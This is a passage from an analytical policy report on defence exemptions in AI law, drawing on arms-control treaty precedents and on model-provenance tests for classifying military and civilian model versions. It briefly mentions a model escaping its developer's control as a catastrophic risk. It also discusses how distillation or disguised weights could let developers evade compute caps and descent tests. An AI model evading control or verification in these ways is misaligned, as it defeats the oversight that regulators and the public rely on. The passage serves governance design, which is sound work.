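The convention is not yet in force. By June, 21 parties had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Stoyanova, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, made in May by the EU, which is not a member state (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

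### Federal activity under California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* has no general exemption for military models. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Counted this way, only the defence version in the example from the start of this reference would be a frontier model under SB 53. The public version, at a little over 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, stays below the threshold, but the extra training takes the defence version to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

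A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and the Pentagon seems to qualify as a third party. The report must list the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. An intelligence agency might want to keep both secret, but the law lets developers redact what they must for national security if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

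This duty may not cover some defence work, because the definition of deployment excludes supplying a model mainly so that the recipient can help develop or evaluate it. A prototype like those in Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract might fall under this exclusion, at least until soldiers began to use it for ordinary work.

The law requires developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This means the risk of an incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from "Lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore need not treat a lawful American air strike planned with its model as a catastrophic risk, even if it kills more than 50 people. The exception would not cover a British or Japanese strike.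 It is less clear whether it would cover a model that escapes control on a Pentagon network, because the Pentagon's use of the model would be lawful but the danger would come from the model itself.

SB 53 also appears not to apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If so, selling a model to the Pentagon would not by itself exempt it from the law, but a contract term that forbade the company to publish anything about the model could override the duty to publish. An agency and its supplier could then largely decide between themselves how much the public learned about a defence version.

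The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), and seems to remain in force. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers* notes, so Congress could still displace it. Its definition of a frontier model may also change, because California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update it.

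### Arguments over broad defence exemptions

Sovereignty is the usual legal argument for a broad exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a regulation that ignored this would risk a court challenge. The EU's legislators also cited the operational needs of security agencies, which include secrecy.

Supporters also argue that exempt systems are still subject to other rules. Recital 24 calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Gambula told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Human rights law applies as well. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (2023), a legal advocacy group, stresses that the European Convention on Human Rights does not exempt national security, but lets states restrict rights on that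 ground by law and only as far as necessary and proportionate. The group used this to argue against an exemption, reasoning that a new treaty should not offer less protection than an old one.

The argument for leaving military AI to other law is strong for the use of weapons but much weaker for training. The laws of war govern whom an army may attack and how, but they don't limit how much compute a company may use to train a language model. Treaty drafters could accept recital 24's reasoning about lethal force and still see no reason to exempt a training run.

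Critics reply that technology crosses the boundary between military and civilian use in both directions. Besliu cites reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Google Photos alongside a commercial face recognition system to help identify potential targets. In the other direction, Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, pointed out that agencies routinely use tools built to detect terrorists against street activists. Ajanovic argued that by the time a military system reaches a civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model.

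Some products are designed for both military and civilian use from the start. The Spanish company Indra is developing IndraMind to automate critical defence operations and modernise civil infrastructure. Under a strict reading of "exclusively", the AI Act should cover such a product. This may be difficult to enforce because, according to Besliu, no EU institution can track what happens to AI from European Defence Fund projects after they end.

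Another worry is that "national security" is a broad term. Writing about the Council of Europe's convention, SecurityWeek observed that a government can describe almost anything as a matter of national security when tensions are high. A treaty with the same wording would depend on each government to use the exemption sparingly, and a government in an AI race would have a strong reason not to.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper about commercial models in military intelligence and targeting, argues that controls against the spread of military AI can't work while armed forces repurpose commercial models and those models are trained on personal data.

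On balance, critics of the military exemption have the better case on general-purpose models, because a language model can move from a ministry to a hospital within hours. Exempting a tank's fire-control software has little effect on civilian regulators, since that software has few civilian uses.

### Proposals that would govern only civilian AI

A 2023 plan by Robert Trager and co-authors nevertheless leaves out military AI. Under the plan, an international organisation would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or models, for their oversight of civilian AI. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains relied on AI from uncertified states. Leaving out military AI presumably makes such a plan easier for governments to accept.

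Certification of this kind would work reasonably well for a shared base model. The organisation would check whether a state properly supervises its AI companies, and a national regulator could supervise the base model's training regardless of who the later customers were. But the regulator would need to know whether its authority ended when the company started retraining a copy for the defence ministry. If each state decided this for itself, two certified states could treat the same defence version differently.

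*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the AI Act, suggests a separate agreement for military AI. It warns that leaving exclusively military systems unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks, and proposes that the Act's risk classification could guide a European framework for military and security uses. Classification would then decide which rules applied to a model, and a mistake would matter less than if military models had no rules. However, the proposal covers only European states, and the developers of the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese.

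### Exempting an actor, a purpose or an object

A clause can exempt an actor, such as a federal government, whatever it does; a purpose, such as national defence, whoever pursues it; or an object, such as a particular kind of model, wherever it is used. The table sorts the clauses into these three types and includes the AI Act's research exclusion for comparison.

| Clause | What it leaves out | Basis | Effect on a commercial model with a defence version |
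|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems supplied or used exclusively for defence or national security | Purpose | The public version stays covered, and the status of a purely military model is unsettled |
| Convention, Article 3(2) | Activities that protect national security | Purpose | The state may leave out the security work but not the civilian work |
| Convention, Article 3(4) | Matters of national defence | Purpose | Work for the army is outside |
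| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Risks from lawful federal activity | Actor | Both versions can be covered, but developers may ignore some of the risks |
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems or models developed and put into service only for scientific research | Object, defined by its purpose | None, because the models also have other uses |

SB 53's apparent rule on federal contracts would depend on an actor too, though only where the contract and the law conflict.

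None of the defence clauses exempts a model itself, which fits a wider pattern in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Yet, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it.

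A law about use can sensibly exempt a purpose or an actor, because it regulates what happens on each server. If a cap on training copied Article 2(3), someone would have to decide before the run began whether its purpose was exclusively military, with little to go on except the company's word.

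## How have earlier treaties classified different versions of the same machine?

Cold War arms negotiators also had difficulty taking a government's word. States built tankers on bomber airframes and made permitted missiles in factories that had made banned ones. The treaties therefore had to specify which features distinguished one version from another and how the other side could check them.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

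The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This included the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals where it had also assembled the SS-20.

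Later accounts disagree about how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them externally identical, while The Moscow Times (2012) described the SS-25 as slightly larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the history of the American inspection agency, reports that the first stages were physically similar, as were the size and weight of the missiles' canisters. But the SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. The missiles were hard to tell apart when sealed in their canisters.

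Article VI of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) bans the production of intermediate-range missiles and their stages. That ban alone could have led to repeated disputes about the permitted SS-25, whose first stage resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. The article therefore lets each side produce a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. An inspector might not be able to tell the two stages apart by looking at them, but the permitted stage must not fit the banned missile, since otherwise SS-25 parts could have been used to build SS-20s. Each side could make only one type of look-alike stage.

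In return, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and monitored its exits day and night, though they could not go inside. Large vehicles had to leave through a single gate with one road and one rail line. The inspectors weighed and measured any vehicle that might hold an SS-20, could scan the canisters inside, and could look into an opened canister eight times a year. If they found a covered object large enough to be an SS-20, the Soviet side had to show that it was something else.

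The size check left a gap, because an SS-20 shipped without its canister and front section would have been smaller than the canisters the inspectors were looking for. In an agreed minute of May 1988, reprinted in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the Soviet Union promised that nothing of that intermediate size would leave the plant, so even this very intrusive system relied on a promise at one point.

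Deployed missiles needed another check. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister on a launcher could conceal an SS-20. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989 to establish a benchmark. Inspectors then took readings from outside the canisters at converted bases. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories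 in the United States, notes that the neutron measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear components themselves.

*The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015), by a former inspector, describes a dispute over monitoring at Votkinsk in March 1990. The Americans had declared their giant X-ray machine, CargoScan, ready for use. The Soviets disagreed because they worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details the images would reveal. When a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, the two sides argued over it for more than a week. The inspectors finally looked under the canister's lid and saw three stages, and the Soviets sent the missile away unscanned. The US government called the episode an "ambiguity" instead of a violation, and regular scanning began before the end of the month. It helped that both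 sides had a simple alternative to scanning, which was to open the lid and count the stages.

### Tankers, patrol aircraft and multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, in June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty set a combined limit on missile launchers and heavy bombers, and generally counted every aircraft of a listed bomber type toward this limit. But both sides knew that some aircraft with bomber airframes did other jobs.

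The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, exempted an aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by its own technical means, chiefly satellites. A red stripe on the tail would not have qualified because it has nothing to do with function, nor would removing the wiring that releases the bombs, because satellites could not have seen the change. Replacing the bomb bay with a visibly different structure might have met both requirements.

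The Soviet Union had 31 tankers with the same airframe as its Myasishchev bombers, and it agreed to give the tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

The Tu-142, a Soviet aircraft for hunting submarines, was closely related to the Tu-95 bomber. The negotiators agreed that its current configuration made it a different type, required no modification, and added that the decision set no precedent for classifying future bombers. Existing heavy bombers were also easier to exclude from the narrower category of bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. They needed only an externally observable difference, which did not have to affect what the aircraft could do.

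Warheads were harder to count because a satellite cannot see how many a missile carries under its nose cone. SALT II therefore counted a missile as having multiple independently targetable warheads if either side had ever flight-tested that type with two or more, even if it had also tested the type with one. In two areas of Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, every launcher of intercontinental missiles counted towards the limit for multiple-warhead launchers. These rules deliberately overcounted, treating some single-warhead missiles as multiple-warhead ones so that nobody had to look inside them.

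The Soviet Backfire bomber was too contentious for any of these categories. American officials suspected that it could reach the United States, while Moscow denied that it was a heavy bomber. The treaty left it off its list of heavy bombers, and Brezhnev separately confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). This allowed the two sides to limit the aircraft without agreeing on how to classify it.

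### Bombers that lost their nuclear role

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor New START, signed in 2010, both covered bombers converted from nuclear to conventional missions. A converted bomber keeps its airframe, engines and range, so the treaties classified it by whether it could still carry and release nuclear weapons. START set a separate ceiling of 75 for converted bombers, training bombers and some retired bombers combined. New START excluded converted bombers from its central limits.

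To convert the American B-1B bomber, technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for its cruise missile pylons so that crews could no longer fit the pylons. They also removed the cable connectors that carried arming signals to nuclear weapons. The converted bomber could still fly across an ocean and drop conventional bombs. The Air Force finished the conversions in 2011.

Inspectors examining converted aircraft needed to identify each one. New START's inspection annex, published by the nuclear security non-profit NTI, required each side to give every existing or new heavy bomber a unique identifier and never change it. The treaty also let inspectors use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reported that American inspectors had recently used a new detector design in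 Russia for the first time.

In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that 41 converted B-52H bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements. Such complaints reflect a worry that technicians could reverse a conversion, since replacing a cable or switch is much easier than replacing a wing.

START II, a 1993 treaty that never entered into force, would have let each side reassign up to 100 bombers to conventional missions without disabling them. The owner would have had to base them apart from its nuclear bombers, keep their crews out of nuclear training and give the aircraft visible differences. It could have returned a bomber to the nuclear role once, but could not then have reassigned it to conventional missions again. This arrangement is closer than a weld to how a government might switch an AI model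 between uses, although it still relied on airfields that satellites could watch.

New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and its rules on identifiers and inspections lapsed with it.

### The CFE Treaty's lists of versions

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Armies build many different vehicles on one chassis, so the negotiators listed the vehicles by name. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, all models and versions of a listed tank count as that tank.

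The rule for troop carriers was more lenient. Many armies had converted some of them into command posts, radio vehicles or repair vehicles, which the protocol lists separately as "look-alikes". The FCDO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the British government's edition of the treaty, defines a look-alike as a vehicle that shares a troop carrier's chassis and looks like one from outside, but has no gun of 20 millimetres or more and cannot carry an infantry squad.

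The treaty specified how to convert a troop carrier into a look-alike. For the MT-LB, a Soviet-designed troop carrier, a state had to remove the squad's seats on the left-hand side and weld the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. It had 40 months to do this, and any MT-LB it had not modified still counted as a troop carrier. States also exchanged photographs of each type. For look-alikes, one photograph had to show the inside, because the feature that determined a vehicle's classification often couldn't be seen from outside.

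The rule for aircraft was stricter. NATO negotiators proposed in 1989 to count any version of a combat aircraft that an air force had modified for another military function, according to *Combat Aircraft* (1989) in Hansard, the record of the British parliament. The final treaty adopted much the same idea, so an aircraft rebuilt for reconnaissance still counted against the limit. The main exception was for trainers. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (Federation of American Scientists) let states remove certain armed trainers from the count, but only models named in the protocol, and only after disarming them completely and certifying the result. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty (Federation of American Scientists) treats this as a form of reduction, so a country above its ceiling could disarm trainers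 instead of scrapping fighters.

Helicopters of the same type could be classified differently. The protocol lists the Soviet Mi-8 both as a multi-purpose attack helicopter, which counted against the limits, and as a combat support helicopter, which did not. The classification depended mainly on whether a particular helicopter could fire guided weapons. Under the helicopter protocol, a state could move a multi-purpose helicopter into the support category by removing the fittings for these weapons and certifying the change. A helicopter that had never had the fittings needed only the certification. The serial number stamped into the airframe identified each helicopter.

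The treaty also had exemptions that depended on who held the equipment or how it was used, rather than on the equipment itself. A troop carrier did not count if it belonged to an internal security force, nor did a tank used exclusively for research and development. If a state repeatedly reported unusually high numbers in some of these exempt groups, the other states could ask it to explain.

The most serious early dispute was about which forces owned the equipment. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover equipment held by its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and it had reassigned army divisions to coastal defence with the same tanks. The other parties objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union accepted additional obligations that took this equipment into account. A company could try something similar under an AI treaty by transferring a commercial model to a defence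 ministry on paper.

The CFE Treaty no longer restrains the main powers. Russia withdrew in 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) asks only whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire arrangement in Ukraine.

### Civil and state aircraft

INF, SALT II, START and the CFE Treaty mostly separated one military machine from another, such as the SS-20 from the SS-25, both of which were nuclear weapons. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international civil aviation, is more relevant to a defence carve-out because it separates civilian aircraft from government ones.

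The 1944 Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft, which may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorisation. The classification depends on how an aircraft is used, not how it is built, so an airliner that an air force uses to move troops is a state aircraft even if it is identical to one that carries tourists. If the air force sells it to an airline, it becomes a civil aircraft.

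Countries check whether an aircraft is civil or state largely through paperwork, including registrations, flight plans and requests for permission to cross a border. They can also search a foreign civil aircraft when it lands. But the Chicago Convention does not define what it means for an aircraft to be "used in" military services, so countries can disagree about whether, for example, a chartered airliner carrying soldiers is a state aircraft. Governments can also exploit the civil category. In the 2000s, the CIA moved prisoners through European airspace on flights presented as civil, which avoided the permission that state flights needed.

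Applied to AI, a rule like Article 3 would classify a model by what it is actually used for. This would work poorly where an army and a hospital use the same servers, because an aircraft makes one flight at a time, but one running copy of a model can answer an army logistics officer and a nurse in the same second.

### Why hardware rules fit AI models poorly

The table sets each approach beside its nearest equivalent for AI models. The equivalents are inferences, as none of these treaties mentions AI.

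| Earlier rule | Nearest equivalent for a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| INF: compare a missile with a measured benchmark | Compare a deployed copy with a declared one, by its hash or its test results | If a retrained copy does not match, the hash does not show what changed |
| SALT II: visible differences that affect function | Retrain a model so that it loses a capability | Further training may restore the capability |
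| SALT II: count every missile of a tested type | Assume that all versions have any dangerous capability that one version has shown | The rule would include many harmless versions |
| START and New START: convert a bomber and track it | Modify one copy and give it a permanent identifier | Someone can copy the weights without the identifier |
| CFE: list types, models and versions | Keep a register of models and their versions | Companies can release versions faster than states can agree on a list |
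| Chicago Convention: look at the use | Classify each deployment by its user | The use can change while the model stays the same |

The most basic difference between AI models and the machines in earlier treaties is that models can be easily copied. Converting a B-1B left the Air Force with one fewer nuclear bomber, but a company that retrains a model usually keeps the original weights and ends up with two models. An inspector could watch the company remove a capability from the government version and learn nothing about an unmodified copy on another server. Inspectors can count the machines a treaty limits, but the number of copies of a model can double in the time it takes to transfer a file.

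A model can also be converted back much faster than a vehicle. To restore an MT-LB, soldiers would have to cut through welds and put the seats back, and inspectors could revisit the vehicle. A model's operator can replace its instructions or switch off a filter in minutes, and loading different weights takes little longer. Retraining takes more work, but reversing it may only require reloading a saved copy. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models make it easy to move from civilian to military use, and that the two are easier to tell apart when conversion is slower.

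Monitoring a single exit, as inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile factory, would also be hard to reproduce for AI models. It worked at Votkinsk because a missile needs a railcar and the treaty allowed only one rail line. Model weights can leave a data centre on a portable drive or through a network cable. States could try to restrict a data centre's outside connections, but they would have to do so at every site that held a copy.

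A defence carve-out also reverses what a state has to prove. The Soviet Union wanted to show that its tankers could not do the work of the bombers that SALT II limited. Under a treaty that limits civilian AI and exempts military AI, a government would instead want to show that its model is military. The closest parallel to a disabled bomb bay would be a change that made the defence version useless for civilian work. Fine-tuning a model on intelligence reports doesn't do this, since the model would probably still write software and explain a medical diagnosis. There is no obvious part to remove that would prevent this without also making the model worse at its military job.

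### What inspectors could measure

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, see the lack of physical measurements as a central obstacle. Trained experts can independently check satellite photographs and neutron readings against objective standards. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting potentially harmful outcomes before they occur. Research into the internal workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

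Fujimoto and Benz are right about predicting behaviour, but classifying a version sometimes requires less. Inspectors could compare hashes to check whether an army's copy is the same as the public one, which is far more precise than using a neutron detector with a 50 percent tolerance. They would still have to be sure that the file they checked was the one running. Training compute also depends on physical chips and electricity, and Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe compute as quantifiable and verifiable.

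Neutron measurements could distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 because warheads emit neutrons and the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads. Once a company has retrained a model, no known property of the weight file distinguishes a military version from a civilian one. Inspectors could give both versions the same test questions, but a good score on military planning might come from general ability, and a refusal might hide an ability that further training would bring out. Defence ministries would probably also resist such tests to protect secrets, much as the Soviets resisted CargoScan.

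Fujimoto and Benz suggest applying compute limits specifically to military AI. They hypothesise that compute is more closely related to particular risks in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Their proposal is almost the opposite of a treaty that exempts military systems, but both would need a boundary between military and civilian AI. They define a military AI system as one that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use, so an unmodified commercial chatbot would qualify once an army used it. If the limits applied to the chatbot's training, they could restrict a civilian company because one of its customers was an army.

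Fujimoto and Benz also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which may be a more relevant precedent than missiles. It still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capabilities, and the overlap between peaceful and military uses for most of the underlying biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. But frontier training is still concentrated in a few companies with very large data centres, which gives inspectors a better starting point than thousands of biology laboratories would.

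The most useful older rules for AI are therefore those that depend least on examining each machine. SALT II's rule on multiple warheads needed only a record of what a missile type had done in tests. The INF Treaty counted the longest stage of a dismantled missile as a complete missile, and START did the same with the first stage, according to the text published by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor. These rules prevented either side from escaping the limits by storing its missiles in pieces. An AI treaty could similarly count a base model as soon as a company had trained it, whatever versions the company planned to make from it.

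## Does a version take the status of the model it came from?

A treaty that counted every base model as soon as a company trained it would still need to give the company's later versions a status. Under a lineage test, each version would take its parent's status, however the company hosted, instructed or retrained it.

### The case for following descent

The best argument for this test is that a model's general training creates most of its capabilities, including some that nobody set out to teach it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post for two of its most capable products, describes how researchers asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was of a kind used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's models outperformed specialised protein models, although the company had not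 explicitly trained them for this task. Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Suppose a defence ministry bought such a model for research on defending against biological weapons, and the company first fine-tuned it on classified reports. The dangerous ability would still have come from the civilian training, even if the copy were relabelled as military.

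Descent is also fixed, because no one can change which weights a training run started from. By contrast, a ministry can stop using a model, a company can amend a contract and an operator can switch off a filter. A test based on descent would also not require inspectors to judge anyone's intentions. The public and defence versions of a model come from the same pre-training run, so they share much more than the outward likeness that the INF Treaty allowed between missile stages.

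The argument depends on how companies build models, which could change. If a company used more compute on reinforcement learning for a ministry than on pre-training, it would be harder to argue that the civilian run produced most of the final model.

### The European Commission's lifecycle rule

The clearest existing lineage rule is in section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. Companies develop models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so the Commission defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, not with any small experimental runs before it. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the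 same model.

The rule matters because a provider's duties to document a model and to manage any systemic risk last for the whole lifecycle.

The Commission judges changes by other actors differently. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes, even those it did not make, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name.

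Suppose the extra training for a defence version uses half as much compute as the base model did. If the company does it, the result is still the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the provider's later work as "never a new model". If the ministry's engineers run the same code on the same data, they have probably made a new model, even though the two files could in principle be identical. The Commission did not write the rule for defence, and the AI Act excludes exclusively military systems, so the example only shows what would happen if a treaty copied the rule.

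Such a treaty would give companies a reason to leave the last stage of training to the ministry. A footnote in the guidelines offers a partial remedy. It suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and mentions customers who fine-tune a model through the provider's interface. By that standard, Anthropic's retraining of Claude Gov before delivery counts as Anthropic's modification because the company still holds the weights, while any retraining after delivery would count as the government's.

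A treaty could remove the incentive by applying the same rules regardless of who did the training. That seems preferable, since a model's capabilities do not depend on whose engineers started the training run. The treaty would then have to place duties on ministries as well as companies, but it would have to bind governments anyway for anyone to be able to withdraw a model from a military network.

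The lifecycle rule can also preserve a status that a model ought to lose. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that a provider could modify one of these models and argue that the 2027 deadline still applies because it is the same model. Similarly, if a treaty exempted every model trained before it came into force, a company could keep training an old model for years without losing the exemption. To prevent this, the drafters would have to exempt only the training completed by that date.

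The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they guide the Commission's enforcement, which can include fines. In May 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the original July 2025 text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that the EU amended the Act itself in 2026, but the lifecycle rule comes from the guidelines.

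### What counts as descent

A treaty between rivals would need a tighter definition than the Commission's broad one, which suits a regulator who can judge each case. Under one workable definition, a model descends from another if its developer started training from the other model's weights or calculated the new weights from them. This covers exact copies, fine-tuned versions and copies with weights rounded to a lower precision.

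It also covers merged models, which engineers make by combining the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. These parent models may differ in status. If one military parent were enough to exempt a merged model, a company could exempt its next public model by mixing in a trace of a military one. One civilian parent should therefore make the merged model civilian, and its compute total should include the training of all its parents.

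A company can also make two versions from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Suppose it saves one after 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, finishes the public version with another 10<sup>25</sup>, and separately trains a defence version from the checkpoint with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company never releases the checkpoint, and neither finished version descends from the other. Under a treaty that considered only descent from a *released* model, the defence version would appear to have no civilian parent. The Commission's rule avoids this by tracing both versions to the start of the same pre-training run. Counted from there, the defence version has used 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and exceeds the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> in the earlier example, while the public version stays below it.

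Distillation is the hardest case. A developer has one model, the teacher, produce many answers and trains another model, the student, on them. The student can start from random weights, so it need not use any of the teacher's weights, but it can still acquire many of the teacher's abilities. Anthropic tries to stop customers from distilling Fable 5 because this could spread near-frontier capabilities without the safeguards.

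If a treaty ignored distillation, a company could train an enormous exempt model for a defence ministry, use it to generate training data for a much smaller public model, and report only the smaller run. The Commission's guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, which suggests that a provider's distilled version may still be the same model. They do not discuss a distilled model that has had its own large pre-training run. Such a model would seem to begin a new lifecycle.

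Counting every trace of distillation would go too far in the other direction. AI models now write much of the text on the internet, so almost any new model learns something from older ones. A treaty could instead treat a student as a descendant if its developer deliberately used the teacher to produce a substantial part of the training data. Negotiators would still have to put a number on "substantial", and the Commission's guidelines don't include one.

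### Which way status should pass

Military versions of a civilian base model should keep its civilian status. Making a military version should not change the base model's status, because fine-tuning one copy for an army would then exempt the whole pre-training run.

Military status should not automatically pass down either. A defence ministry might pay a company to pre-train a model exclusively for military use, and the company might later use those weights to make a public product. If the product inherited the exemption, every company would have a reason to do its pre-training under a defence contract. The exemption should therefore end once a civilian version appears, and the treaty should count all the training behind that version, including the previously exempt run.

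This resembles the AI Act's rule for military systems that move into civilian use, but a cap on training would have to apply it retrospectively. Inspectors might need to verify a run that had ended years earlier in a classified facility. The treaty could require the ministry to deposit a hash of its training records when each run finished. The hash would reveal nothing about the records. If inspectors later gained access to the records, they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered them since the deposit, but not whether they were accurate to begin with.

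### Testing descent from weights, outputs and records

If a government denied that its model descended from a civilian one, inspectors could look for evidence in the weights. Each independent training run starts from its own random numbers, so the weights of unrelated models should not match in detail. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that requires both models' weights. It measures how similar the weights and internal activity are, then repeats the comparison with simulated copies that would have been equally likely if the models were unrelated.

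The result is an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. Inspectors could set the false-alarm rate by choosing how small a p-value to require. In a trial on all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models, the researchers correctly identified every related pair. The method still worked when one of the models had been fine-tuned on a large amount of text.

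This version of the test assumes that nobody has disguised the weights or changed the model's architecture. The researchers built another test for those cases. It matches the internal activity of the two models and is robust to deliberate disguise.

These results are strong, but a treaty would need more than a test of independence. If two models are not independent, one may descend from the other or both may branch from one checkpoint, and the p-value alone cannot distinguish these cases. A distilled student that started from its own random weights would count as independent, however much it had learned from the teacher. The ministry would also have to give inspectors its weights, or at least let them run the test inside its own facility and leave with only the result.

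Tests on a model's outputs need much less access. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that checks whether two models' answers are more alike than those of models known to be unrelated. In tests on more than 600 models, the method missed 10 to 20 percent of the real parent-child pairs, and 5 to 10 percent of the pairs it identified were wrong.

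That might be good enough for a company that wants to know where to look for violations of its licence, but it is too weak to support one government's accusation against another without other evidence. The largest model in the trials had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the error rates might be quite different for the models a treaty would cover.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer output test that requires the source model's logits (the scores it gives to every possible next fragment of text) but only ordinary written answers from the suspected descendant. This could suit a treaty fairly well, since the company could provide the logits for its civilian model and the ministry would only have to let inspectors put questions to its version. The method also treats two deployments of the same model as related even if their configurations differ.

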